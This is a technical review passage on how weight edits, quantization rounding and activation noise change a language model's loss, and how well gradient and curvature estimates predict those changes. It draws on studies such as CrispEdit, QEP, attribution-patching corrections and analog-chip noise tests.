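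*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* examined how a quadratic model of the loss fails to predict training paths. The model used the full Hessian, which has negative curvature in some directions. In a direction with curvature −1, a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the displacement by 1.1 at each step, and a lower learning rate only slows the growth. The quadratic model therefore diverged at every learning rate, while real training stayed stable.

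The researchers next added just enough curvature in all directions to cancel the most negative curvature. In the run they show, the corrected quadratic model was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, where real training remained stable. They examined over 3,000 saved copies from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights, and found that the learning rate above which the corrected model diverges was often close to the one in use. Training could move away from this threshold after a large cut in the learning rate, and it stayed below the threshold when batches were small.

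These findings can mostly be reconciled. Meterez and colleagues used the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, so they avoided that cause of divergence, and they got their best results after the learning rate had fallen. In their stability tests, most of training was also within a factor of two of the threshold. But they dispute the exception for small batches, because simulations of at most 50 steps process too few tokens at that batch size to reveal an instability.

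The quadratic estimate may still be accurate for a known weight change even if a path diverges, because the diverging path reaches weights that the real model never visits. To estimate the effect of an already computed edit, the quadratic only has to be accurate between the old and new weights.

### Editing along flat directions

Curvature can also help choose an edit. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) looks for weight changes that teach a model new facts while barely affecting a capability loss, measured on reference text such as Wikipedia passages. It approximates the curvature of this loss with K-FAC and identifies the directions of highest curvature that together account for a chosen share of the total. It then fine-tunes the model on the new facts, removing the part of the gradient along those directions at every step.

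Suppose the capability loss has curvatures of 4 and 0.01 along two weights, and the edit loss has a slope of −1 along both. Raising each weight by 0.1 lowers the edit loss by about 0.2 and raises the capability loss by about 0.02. Raising only the second weight, by 0.2, lowers the edit loss by the same amount to first order but raises the capability loss by 0.0002.

This calculation assumes that the capability loss has no slope at the original weights. To avoid the assumption, Ikram and colleagues constrain a Bregman divergence instead of the loss change:

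D = ℓ(z₁) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)·(z₁ − z₀)

Here ℓ is the loss at one position, and z₀ and z₁ are the logits before and after the edit. The last term subtracts the linear estimate of the change in loss, computed from the gradient at z₀. D therefore has zero gradient at the original weights, even if training stopped well short of a minimum, and its Hessian there is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix.

For cross-entropy, D equals the KL divergence from the original model, because the correct token's logit enters the loss linearly and so cancels out of D. If a token has a probability of 0.2 and its logit alone rises by 1, the loss falls by 0.705 when that token is correct and rises by 0.295 when it isn't. D is 0.095 in both cases. The constraint omits the gradient term, which is still part of the loss change.

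Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and compared several methods. One was AlphaEdit, which tries to leave a layer's outputs unchanged on the reference text. The scores for one set of edits, in percent, were:

| | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | AlphaEdit | CrispEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited facts answered correctly | 2.1 | 46.8 | 70.1 | 80.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.5 | 69.3 | 52.7 | 69.5 |
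| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.3 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 67.9 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 50.7 | 48.7 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 58.0 | 43.0 | 40.5 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.5 | 50.0 | 45.5 | 76.0 |

Across three sets of edits, CrispEdit lowered the average of the five capability scores by 0.1 to 0.8 points. These declines could be due to chance, because each evaluation used 200 examples per task, which gives a single score near 70% a standard error of about 3 points. The damage from ordinary fine-tuning is far too large to be due to chance. Some other methods preserved the capabilities equally well but made fewer successful edits. UltraEdit, for example, got 20.0% of the edited facts right. CrispEdit's success rate fell to 57.4% when the prompt was just the question, without a question-and-answer template.

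AlphaEdit's rule, that an edit must leave a layer's outputs on the reference text unchanged, is stricter than it needs to be. Ikram and colleagues prove that any such edit has zero Gauss–Newton curvature. An edit that does change those outputs can also have zero curvature, because later layers may not pass the change on. The researchers say AlphaEdit has to loosen its rule to fit the edits in, and this harms other abilities.

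The benchmark scores support the choice of directions, but they don't test the predicted loss change. Ikram and colleagues checked the curvature more closely on a small image classifier trained first on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. Avoiding steep directions of the exact Hessian preserved its skill on digits well, and the Gauss–Newton and K-FAC approximations worked nearly as well. They recomputed the curvature whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

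### Edits to post-training weight differences

Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or a reasoning model, changes the model's weights. In *On the Editability of Delta Parameters in Post-Trained Models*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) multiplied a random share p of these changes by a number k and rescaled the rest so that the expected value of each change stayed the same. For example, setting k = 0 and p = 0.5 deletes half of the changes and doubles the others. Setting k = −1 reverses the signs of the chosen changes.

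Because the choice is random, the average first-order term is zero and the interactions between weights average out, as they do for independent noise. The expected second-order term is

½ I Σᵢ cᵢ Δwᵢ², with I = p(1 − k)² / (1 − p)

where Δwᵢ is the post-training difference for weight i and cᵢ is its curvature. Apart from I, this is Optimal Brain Damage's saliency formula with the difference in place of the weight. Tang and colleagues call I the editing intensity. The variance of the first-order term is also proportional to it, so a single high-intensity edit can stray far from the average.

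Deleting half of the differences gives an intensity of 1, and deleting 90% gives 9. Reversing half gives 4, which explains why models tolerate fewer reversals than deletions. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's scores on school mathematics problems hardly fell at intensities up to 2, which corresponds to deleting two thirds of the differences or reversing one third. Above 2, scores declined as the intensity rose.

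The limit of 2 comes from one model and one benchmark. The intensity doesn't include the curvature or the size of the differences. It can rank random edits to the same model, but predicting a loss change in nats would also require the sum over the weights. Tang and colleagues call their analysis a qualitative explanation and warn that higher-order terms and interactions may matter at high intensities.

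The formula also depends on the edits being random. Deleting half of the differences and doubling the rest moves the weights the same distance as doubling all of them. But the random edit moves some weights back toward their pretrained values and others further away, so the first-order contributions tend to cancel, whereas doubling everything moves every weight further in the direction post-training took it. Tang and colleagues found that scores fell noticeably when they changed the average size of the differences while keeping their signs. Replacing the individual sizes with a single shared value had little effect as long as the average stayed the same.

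## How does an error in one layer travel to the output?

A weight perturbation affects the loss only through the activations it changes. If a linear layer multiplies its input x by the matrix W, adding ΔW to the weights gives

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

Changing a linear layer's weights from W to W + ΔW has exactly the same effect on the rest of the model as adding the vector ΔWx to the layer's output, where x is the layer's input. This holds however large ΔW is. Noise in the activations takes the same form, since an error e in the input becomes an error We in the output. We can therefore track both kinds of error with the same tools. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (Chen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in Qwen3-32B. On web text, rounding only the weights or only the activations to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.019 nats, and rounding both raised it by 0.036.

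Rounding fixes ΔW, but the error in a layer's output, ΔWx, also depends on the input x. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the weight errors separately from their alignment with the activations. With the same rounded weights, school mathematics problems produced larger errors relative to the layers' outputs than Wikipedia text did, mainly because their activations aligned more closely with the weight errors. The alignment also depends on the rounding method. AWQ, which rescales weights to protect inputs with large activations, made fairly small weight errors at 3 bits, but their closer alignment with the activations offset part of that advantage.

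### The four parts of the error

Suppose the residual stream entering a block is h, and the block adds F(h) to it. In the perturbed model the stream has already picked up an error δ, and the block computes a slightly different function, F̂. The error leaving the block is then

δ′ = δ + [F(h + δ) − F(h)] + [F̂(h) − F(h)] + interaction

The first term is the inherited error. The second is the original block's response to that error, and the third is the new error from the block's own weights. The interaction is how much the inherited error changes the new error.

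Xu (2026), in *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization*, writes the four terms of the error leaving a linear block as δ + Wδ + ΔWh + ΔWδ. If we use single numbers in place of vectors and matrices, with h = 10, δ = 0.5, W = 0.2 and ΔW = 0.01, the error is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.705. If W were −0.2 instead, the response Wδ would be −0.1, which would cancel the new error ΔWh and reduce the total to 0.505.

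### The worst case

A bound on the final error has to allow for the least favourable response in every block. Suppose a change in the input of perturbed block m can change what the block adds by at most K_m times as much, and block ℓ makes a new error of length at most ε_ℓ. Each block then multiplies the inherited error by at most 1 + K_m. Xu proves that after L blocks

length of the final error ≤ Σ ε_ℓ (1 + K_ℓ₊₁)(1 + K_ℓ₊₂) … (1 + K_L)

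where the sum runs over all the blocks. With K = 0.5 everywhere, an error that has 31 blocks still to pass can grow by a factor of 1.5³¹, or about 290,000.

The error grows this much only if every block responds as strongly as possible and in exactly the same direction as the error. If the responses are just as strong but perpendicular to the error, its length grows by a factor of √1.25 per block, or only 32 times over 31 blocks. If they point directly against the error, less than a billionth of it is left. Predicting the final error therefore requires knowing the directions of the responses as well as their strength.

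Xu's experiments use single synthetic layers, so they don't measure how errors grow across blocks. Chen and colleagues measured this and found growth far below the worst case, even in a randomly initialized Qwen3-32B. The length of the error after ℓ blocks was roughly proportional to ℓ^0.8, a 28-fold increase from the first block to the 64th, including the new errors made along the way.

### The gain of each block

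Zhou and colleagues replaced the worst-case factors with measured ones. They define R as the squared length of the error divided by the squared length of the original residual stream. To find how a block changes an error it inherits, they pass the perturbed stream through the original block and compare R before and after. The ratio is the block's gain, G. If Q is the relative squared size of the new error, then

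R after the block ≈ G × R before the block + Q

This leaves out the interaction and any overlap between the new error and the inherited one. Each later block multiplies an early error by its gain, so small differences in gain compound. Over 31 blocks, a constant gain of 1.1 makes R 19 times larger, while a gain of 0.95 reduces it to a fifth.

The gains were measured in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, after GPTQ had rounded the weights to 3 bits. Error inherited from earlier blocks, as changed by the current block, made up the largest share of the total at every depth. New errors mattered mostly in the early blocks, and the interaction between new and inherited error was comparatively small. In the middle layers, the two smallest models amplified the error block after block, whereas the larger models mostly passed it on unchanged or slightly reduced, apart from a few isolated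 peaks in the gain. The larger models also made smaller new errors in most layers.

The benchmark results are consistent with both advantages. At 3 bits, the 0.6B model kept 31% of its original above-chance score, and the 14B model kept 88%. At 2 bits, no model in the series kept more than 9%.

Zhou and colleagues started from zero error, applied the recurrence block by block, and reproduced the accumulated error well. On a logarithmic scale, R² was 0.98 for a commonsense reasoning benchmark and 0.92 for mathematics problems. The terms omitted from the recurrence still mattered in some layers, especially for the 8B model on mathematics. The recurrence describes the error well, but this test didn't predict the error in advance, because measuring each gain required the rounded model's activations. The test also doesn't show whether gains measured with one rounding method would work for another.

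A correct R does not guarantee a correct ranking of the damage either. Zhou and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the same family, using the ratio of total signal to total error over all layers and channels. This ratio agreed with the benchmark results in only 47.7% of pairs, no better than chance. Using the typical channel in each layer instead raised the agreement to between 88% and 89%. A few channels with very large activations can dominate the total, and R could have the same problem because it is also a total over channels.

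### Responses that cancel part of the error

Chen and colleagues studied the directions that the worst-case bound ignores. They rounded weights to a 4-bit format in which groups of 16 weights share a scale, and left the unembedding matrix unrounded. The rounding errors were about 9.5% of the size of the weights in both trained and randomly initialized models. But by the last block, the error relative to the residual stream was 3.7 to 7.9 times larger in the random versions of five Qwen3, OLMo3 and Gemma3 models than in the trained versions. Small weight errors therefore can't fully explain why trained models tolerate rounding.

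If Δu is the total change in what a block adds to the stream, then

‖δ′‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Δu‖² + 2 δ·Δu

The last term is negative when Δu points partly against the inherited error. Suppose the inherited error has length 3 and Δu has length 1. If they are perpendicular, the squared error rises from 9 to 10. If the cosine of the angle between them is −1/6, the last term is −1 and the squared error stays at 9. Because the inherited error is usually longer than Δu, even a slightly negative cosine can cancel much of the growth.

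In the trained Qwen3-32B, this term cancelled 50.2% of the squared error that the first 48 blocks would otherwise have added. In the random version, it was at most 0.16% of the added amount in any block. When Chen and colleagues measured the error relative to the stream, the opposition offset 63.4% of the added error over all 64 blocks. Changes in the stream's length offset another 18.4%, mostly in the later blocks.

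An experiment on blocks 17 to 48 tested whether this opposition limits the error. Turning each Δu perpendicular to the inherited error during the computation, while keeping its length, made the final relative error 2.94 times larger. Reversing Δu wherever it opposed the inherited error made the final error 8.41 times larger. Both interventions sharply increased the KL divergence from the original model. Some of the increase occurs because a larger error also makes Δu larger in later blocks.

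The opposition comes almost entirely from how a block responds to its perturbed input. Chen and colleagues computed the effect of the rounded weights on the original input separately from the effect of changing the input. The two effects had similar lengths, but the direct weight effect was almost perpendicular to the inherited error in every block, with a cosine within 0.02 of zero. The response to the changed input accounted for 99.9% of the cancellation. This helps explain why Zhou and colleagues could leave out the overlap between new and inherited errors, because their gains already included the cancellation.

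A backward pass through the original model also captures these responses, at least for small errors, because the gradient at a layer's output is computed through all the later blocks. K-FAC's matrix G therefore includes the responses to first order, whereas GPTQ's objective leaves them out.

The cancelling responses develop during training. In OLMo3-7B and two Pythia models, the cosine between δ and Δu was near zero at the start and negative in most blocks by the end. Chen and colleagues don't know why, but they raise the possibility that randomness in training favours weights that correct small disturbances. In Qwen3-4B, the pattern was nearly the same whether they used simple rounding, GPTQ or AWQ.

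How fast the error grows also depends on the input text. In Qwen3-32B, the relative error rose faster on mathematics problems than on web text after about block 36, because the later blocks' outputs were larger relative to the residual stream. Rescaling those outputs to match the ratio on web text cut the final squared relative error from 0.121 to 0.062.

### From the last block to the logits

Rounding raised Qwen3-32B's loss on web text by only 0.019 nats, even though the error after the last block was still about 15% of the length of the residual stream. The loss rose so little partly because, in a space with 5,120 dimensions, a turn in a random direction hardly moves the final vector toward or away from any particular row of the unembedding matrix. A token's logit depends on the angle between the final vector and that token's row. Over three kinds of text, rounding turned the final vector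 by 12.5° on average but changed its angle to a typical row by only 0.16°.

A change of 0.16° shifts the cosine between a row and the final vector by up to 0.0028. This isn't always negligible, because most rows are nearly perpendicular to the final vector and so have cosines near zero. The shift is a fifth of the logit for a row with a cosine of 0.014, but only 1.4% for a row with a cosine of 0.2. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the highest-ranked tokens had the smallest relative changes in their logits. The log-probabilities of these tokens also changed least, which matters more for the loss. Even so, rounding changed the model's top choice at 10.7% of the positions in web text.

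### Correcting for growth at low bit widths

Arai and Ichikawa (2025) found stronger error growth in Llama-2-7B in *Quantization Error Propagation*. They rounded only the first ten blocks, to 2, 3 or 4 bits, and kept the rest at full precision. The squared error grew roughly exponentially through the rounded blocks and kept growing through the others, even though those blocks added no rounding error.

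They also offer a proof that errors grow exponentially through a plain chain of layers without residual connections. The proof assumes that each layer's maximum stretch factor is greater than one. This isn't enough to show that errors must grow, because an actual error may lie in a direction that the layer stretches less or shrinks.

Their method, QEP, adjusts each layer to compensate for the error it inherits. Ordinary layer-by-layer rounding compares the original and rounded weights on the same inputs. QEP instead tries to match the original layer's output on its original inputs, X, using the inputs that the layer receives in the rounded model, X̂. Before rounding, it moves the weights to

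W* = W + αW(X − X̂)X̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹

With α = 1, W* is the best fit to the original output. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 1, and its inputs on two tokens have fallen from 1 and 2 to 0.8 and 1.6. The formula raises the weight to 1.25, which restores both outputs. Arai and Ichikawa used α = 0.5 in most layers because a full correction can overfit the calibration data. With α = 0.5, the weight in this example would rise only to 1.125.

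They combined the correction with four rounding methods, including QuIP, which first rotates the weights to spread out large values. Llama-2-7B's perplexities on Wikipedia text, without and then with the correction, were:

| Rounding method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest | 6.12 → 6.02 | 539.87 → 17.31 | 17,784 → 97,153 |
| GPTQ | 6.08 → 5.93 | 10.88 → 7.90 | 13,051 → 7,214 |
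| AWQ | 5.83 → 5.76 | 15.30 → 11.13 | 199,449 → 229,888 |
| QuIP | 8.43 → 5.75 | 12.05 → 6.15 | 65.59 → 11.97 |

With GPTQ, the correction lowered the loss by 0.025 nats at 4 bits and by 0.32 nats at 3 bits. At 2 bits, it restored a usable model only with QuIP. The other three methods had damaged the model too badly, and the correction raised perplexity for two of them. The QuIP figures are the best of several random seeds, but QuIP's advantage with the correction also held on average over five seeds.

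### How growth and cancellation fit together

An error can grow even when a block partly cancels it. Suppose a block makes no new error, and its response to the inherited error is half as long as that error, with a cosine of −0.1 between them. The squared error is then multiplied by 1 + 0.25 − 0.1 = 1.15. With a cosine of zero it would be multiplied by 1.25, so the negative cosine removes 40% of the growth. The error would shrink only if the cosine were below −0.25. In the first 48 blocks of Qwen3-32B, cancellation removed half of the added squared error, and the other half accumulated.

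The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement. Arai and Ichikawa report the squared error, while Zhou and colleagues divide it by the squared length of the stream. If the squared error rises by 15% across a block and the squared length of the stream rises by 20%, the first measure rises and the second falls. The choice of measure can't explain all of the growth, because the smallest Qwen3 models amplified the error even relative to the stream.

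The remaining differences are harder to settle because the experiments used different models and bit widths. Chen and colleagues measured cancellation only at 4 bits and did not test Llama-2-7B. Their results suggest that cancellation could weaken when errors are large. At about 0.28% of positions, the length of the rounded model's residual stream differed sharply from the original's, and they left these positions out of their main averages. Including them lowered average cancellation, across several models and kinds of text, from 50.4% to 30.4% of the added error. If larger rounding errors cause such differences in length at many more positions, errors would accumulate faster at 2 and 3 bits, but testing this would require measuring cancellation at those bit widths.

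## How does noise in the intermediate layers affect the estimate?

First-order estimates use a gradient measured on the original model, but a layer in the changed model rarely receives the same inputs as it did in the original. Rounding in earlier layers alters them, and analog hardware adds further errors. The change in loss depends on the gradient in the noisy model, which may differ from the measured one.

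### How noise changes the slope

Let δ be the weight perturbation and ξ the list of errors that other sources add to the activations. Without noise, the first-order estimate is s₀ = gᵀδ. With noise, a Taylor expansion gives the slope along δ as

s(ξ) = s₀ + cᵀξ + ½ ξᵀBξ + smaller terms

Here c holds the rate at which each activation error changes the slope, and B holds the slope's second derivatives with respect to those errors. Suppose the errors are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². The linear term averages to zero but varies with a standard deviation of σ‖c‖. The quadratic term shifts the average slope by ½σ² times the trace of B. Doubling σ therefore doubles the linear term's standard deviation and quadruples the bias.

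For example, suppose one weight has a slope of 0.02 + 0.5ξ + 0.5ξ² and moves by 0.1. The clean gradient predicts a loss change of 0.002 nats whatever the noise, and the errors are:

| Noise σ | Scatter (nats) | Bias (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

If the noise is independent at every token, averaging over 10,000 tokens reduces the scatter at σ = 0.2 to 0.0001 nats. The bias stays at 0.002 nats, as large as the estimate. Rounding errors and the errors of a programmed analog chip are fixed, so the same wrong weights process every token, and some of the scatter remains however much text one uses.

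The linear term is an interaction between the weight change and the activation errors. When those errors come from rounding other layers, the Hessian entries that link layers include this interaction, but K-FAC and estimates that add up each layer's effect separately leave it out. The quadratic term involves third derivatives, so no second-order estimate includes it.

The bias also has a simple interpretation. Noise alone changes the average loss, and the bias is the rate at which that change grows as the weights move along δ. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derived the main part of the average change for Gaussian noise in every hidden layer:

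½ Σₖ σₖ² tr(JₖᵀHJₖ)

Jₖ is the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to the activations of layer k, and H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. In untrained six-layer networks, this term was larger than the remainder at every noise level tested. Small image classifiers trained on the formula had nearly the same test loss curve as those trained with actual noise, which suggests that the formula's slope is also about right, at least in small networks.

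A single standard deviation doesn't fully describe the scatter. In *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that Gaussian noise in the activations produces gradient noise that averages to zero but is skewed and has more extreme values than a Gaussian. An estimate can therefore be close on most passages but badly wrong on a few.

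### Where the small-noise formulas fail

These formulas hold only for small noise and a smooth loss. The loss of a mixture-of-experts model isn't smooth, because a tiny error can send a token to a different expert. Lu and Ni (2026), in *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?*, used the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to predict the KL divergence caused by rounding. For 8-bit rounding of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the true divergence was 4.1 times the prediction. When they scaled the rounding error down to a quarter, the true divergence was 27 times the prediction, whereas a Taylor expansion should become more accurate as the noise shrinks. The share of routing decisions that changed fell only from 11.7% to 6.6%.

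Nobody appears to have tested the noisy-slope formulas by varying the noise in a language model's activations and measuring the error in the loss change predicted from the clean gradient. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) varied the noise in hidden states but measured only accuracy, which stayed within 2–5% of normal when the noise's norm was a fifth of the hidden state's, then fell steeply as the noise increased.

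Lu and Ni came closest to addressing this question, by studying noise in the measurement of the gradient. Many programs compute gradients in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and the rounding errors can grow as the backward pass moves toward the input. On one set of 512 passages, Qwen3-8B's predicted divergence was more than four times too high in bf16 because of only a few passages. For one of them, the sum of squared gradients, weighted by the squared rounding errors, was over 1,200 times its 32-bit value. Leaving out three passages brought the predictions within 16% of the measured divergence.

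The errors hardly affected the first-order term, gᵀδ. The Fisher estimate is more sensitive to them, largely because it squares the gradient. If a measured slope is g plus an independent error e with mean zero, its average is still g, but its average square is g² plus the variance of e. Noise therefore tends to inflate a Fisher estimate even when it leaves a first-order estimate unbiased. For the affected passages, computing the lower half of the backward pass in 32 bits removed most of the inflation.

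### Adding weight and activation effects

A simpler approach estimates the effects of weight errors and activation errors separately, then combines them. *SNIP* (2026), a method for choosing number formats during training, takes the square root of the sum of their squares. This suits first-order effects with independent signs, which partly cancel, but the average second-order effects of independent errors add up in full.

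Chen, Beyer and colleagues found that rounding the weights of Qwen3-32B raised its loss by 0.019 nats, and rounding the activations raised it by the same amount. For both together, SNIP's rule predicts a rise of 0.027 nats and a plain sum predicts 0.038. The measured rise was 0.036, so at this noise level the interaction was small and adding the effects was the better rule.

### What attribution patching shows

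Interpretability researchers have studied a similar failure of clean gradients. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name. They replace one component's activation on the first prompt with its activation on the second, then measure the change in a score such as the log-probability of the right answer. This takes one run per component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass by multiplying each component's gradient by the change δ in its activation.

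Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching came from nonlinear steps in later layers, rather than from the patched neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

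Their remedy adds the second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is now the Hessian of the score with respect to the activation. One Hessian-vector product supplies it. The same quantity gives a reliability score:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |first-order estimate|)

If the first-order estimate is 0.10 and ½δᵀHδ is 0.03, the score is 0.3 and the corrected estimate is 0.13. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. On Pythia-410M, 89% of the components with relative errors above 50% had scores above 0.3. But 40% of all components had scores above 0.3, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

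Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion weights. The table gives the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model identifies which of two people received something, and in the facts task, it completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Gradient only | With second-order term | Second-order, in five steps |
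|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction doubled Pythia-410M's error because the patch was too big for the curvature at its starting point to describe the whole path. Splitting the patch into five steps and remeasuring the slope and curvature at each one fixed this. In theory, five steps reduce the bound on the remainder by a factor of 25.

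Results were worse on the facts task, where even five steps removed only a small part of the error. On Gemma-2-2B, averaging the slope at ten points along the path did no better. The score may change abruptly between the sampled points. A second-order correction is not enough to make the clean gradient reliable for this task.

Many of these errors are systematic. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many components' errors on a single prompt share a sign, and that a component's error tends to recur across prompts. Averaging over more text therefore doesn't remove these errors, but a few exact measurements can reveal the offset. On factual completion, corrections learned from a small set of prompts cut the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79% on new prompts.

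Patching changes activations, so it is only an analogy for changing weights. The analogy is close for a linear layer, where a weight change acts exactly like an error added to the output. But a patch inserts activations from another prompt, which may be a much larger change than a rounding error. Zhang and Wang also patch one component at a time and leave out interactions between components, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Those interactions correspond to the linear term in the noisy slope, so we can't tell from their results how large that term is.

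### Measuring the gradient on the noisy model

In *ScaleBITS*, Li and colleagues tested whether derivatives from the full-precision model still predict a layer's effect on the loss when quantization adds noise to every other layer. They rounded Gemma2-9B to 3 bits, restored one layer at a time to 16 bits, and recorded how much the loss changed. One first-order and two second-order scores from the full-precision model all failed to rank the layers correctly. Gradients from the quantized model tend to overstate the changes, but they ranked the layers correctly in Gemma2-9B, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

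A quadratic loss with two layers can reproduce this pattern. Suppose each layer has one weight with a curvature of 4, the Hessian entry linking the two weights is 3, and the clean gradient is zero. Rounding moves the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. Restoring the first weight then lowers the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08. A clean second-order estimate for that layer alone gives 0.02 because it leaves out the interaction. The slope at the rounded weights is 4 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1, so the noisy gradient gives an estimate of 0.10. This estimate includes the interaction but is too high because the slope decreases as the weight returns to its original value.

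Li and colleagues use the noisy gradient to choose bit widths for small tiles of weights. They start with the whole model at a low bit width, measure the gradient, and give an extra bit to the most sensitive tiles. Once the model reaches its size limit, they move bits from the least sensitive tiles to the most sensitive ones. They remeasure the gradient on the updated model before each round, and undo a swap if it raises the measured loss. For Llama3-8B at 3 to 4 bits, the search took 16 to 36 rounds and at most an hour on one GPU.

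Keeping the gradient from the first round gave consistently worse results on Gemma2-9B. That gradient was already noisy because it came from a quantized model, but it still went out of date as the other tiles changed. The gradient also becomes unstable at extremely low precision, so the search doesn't start from the lowest bit widths.

This is good evidence that clean derivatives can fail at 3 bits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of activation noise. Rounding the other layers changes both the inputs a layer receives and how later layers respond to its output. Separating the two would require an experiment that adds noise only to the activations.

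### Is Gaussian noise a fair substitute?

The noisy-slope formulas treat activation errors as independent random noise. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) tested this assumption by rounding the residual stream at one block. It compared the rounding error with Gaussian noise of the same average size in each coordinate, and with the same rounding error after its signs were flipped at random. An estimate that uses only the squared error in each coordinate predicts the same loss change for all three.

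At 4 bits, the Gaussian noise raised perplexity only 17% as much as the real error did, and the error with random signs raised it 16% as much. At 3 bits, the models kept 0.1% of their original accuracy at copying a repeated pattern under the real error, compared with 68% under Gaussian noise.

The damage came mostly from small values that rounded to zero. With 4 bits and a largest value of 10, the allowed values are about 1.43 apart, so anything smaller than 0.71 in magnitude rounds to zero. The error is then the lost value with its sign flipped. These errors add up instead of canceling as independent noise would.

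Rotating the activations before rounding spreads out the large values and makes the error more like noise. Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested this by rounding the inputs to every linear layer. Without rotation, 93–98% of the values entering the MLP's last matrix rounded to zero at 4 bits. With a full rotation, about a fifth did, and those values carried only 0.5% of the signal's squared length. Gaussian noise then did 81–121% as much damage to pattern copying as the actual rounding error.

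But two errors with nearly the same effect on perplexity can differ in how much they damage the model's recall of facts. On Llama-3.2-3B with rotation, perplexity was 8.94 with Gaussian noise and 8.84 with the real error, a difference of 0.011 nats in loss. Of the 777 trivia questions that the original model answered correctly, the model got 506 wrong with Gaussian noise and 227 wrong with the real error. Randomly flipping the signs of the real error led to 242 wrong answers, so the signs no longer mattered. The variation in the error's size across coordinates and tokens protected the stored facts.

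Perplexity also understated the loss of knowledge from ordinary rounding. In three models, perplexity rose by 6–16% while accuracy on two sets of trivia questions fell by 10–22%, even at the settings that gave the lowest perplexity. These percentages aren't directly comparable, but perplexity also doesn't show which answers were lost. In most of the models tested, rounding removed 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model gave, but only 6–9% of those that all the others gave. Even a perfect prediction of the loss change wouldn't reveal this difference. Perplexity did rank the settings well, agreeing with the trivia results in 33 of 34 pairs.

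The type of random noise also matters in GPT-2. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) replaced activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds them from a small number of features. The reconstruction errors changed the model's predictions more than random noise of the same length with no preferred direction. Random noise with a covariance like that of real activations came closer to the effect of the reconstruction errors, although the match varied by layer.

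Weight rounding errors can also line up with the gradient. In Qwen3-32B at 4 bits, Lu and Ni measured a KL divergence about five times what the Fisher diagonal predicted. Nearly all the excess came from one matrix in the last block, mostly from two of its 25,600 input columns. Rounding the matrix's weights up or down at random removed the alignment. The same matrix in three smaller models showed no such effect, so checking small models would not have exposed the problem.

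### Loss curves under analog noise

Analog chips offer a practical test of how much noise a model tolerates. Feng and colleagues compared matched pairs of autoregressive models, which write text from left to right, and diffusion models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many rounds. When they applied their multiplicative weight noise, with standard deviation σ, in simulation, the diffusion model's loss rose by a smaller percentage.

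Their tests on real chips, at an effective σ of 0.15, gave the same result. They also report provisional noise levels at which the loss would rise by 2%. The table compares these with a σ² rule fitted to the loss on the chips:

| Model | Loss without noise | Loss on chips | σ for a 2% rise, σ² rule | σ for a 2% rise, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 45M weights | 3.412 | 3.451 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
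| Diffusion, 45M weights | 3.465 | 3.494 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Autoregressive, 125M weights | 3.183 | 3.207 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, 125M weights | 3.236 | 3.242 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The rule comes within about 16% of each reported level, so the loss grows roughly as σ² over this range. Because the rule uses a loss already measured with noise, this agreement supports the scaling but doesn't show that the loss can be predicted in advance. Feng and colleagues didn't try to predict the curves from gradients or curvature.

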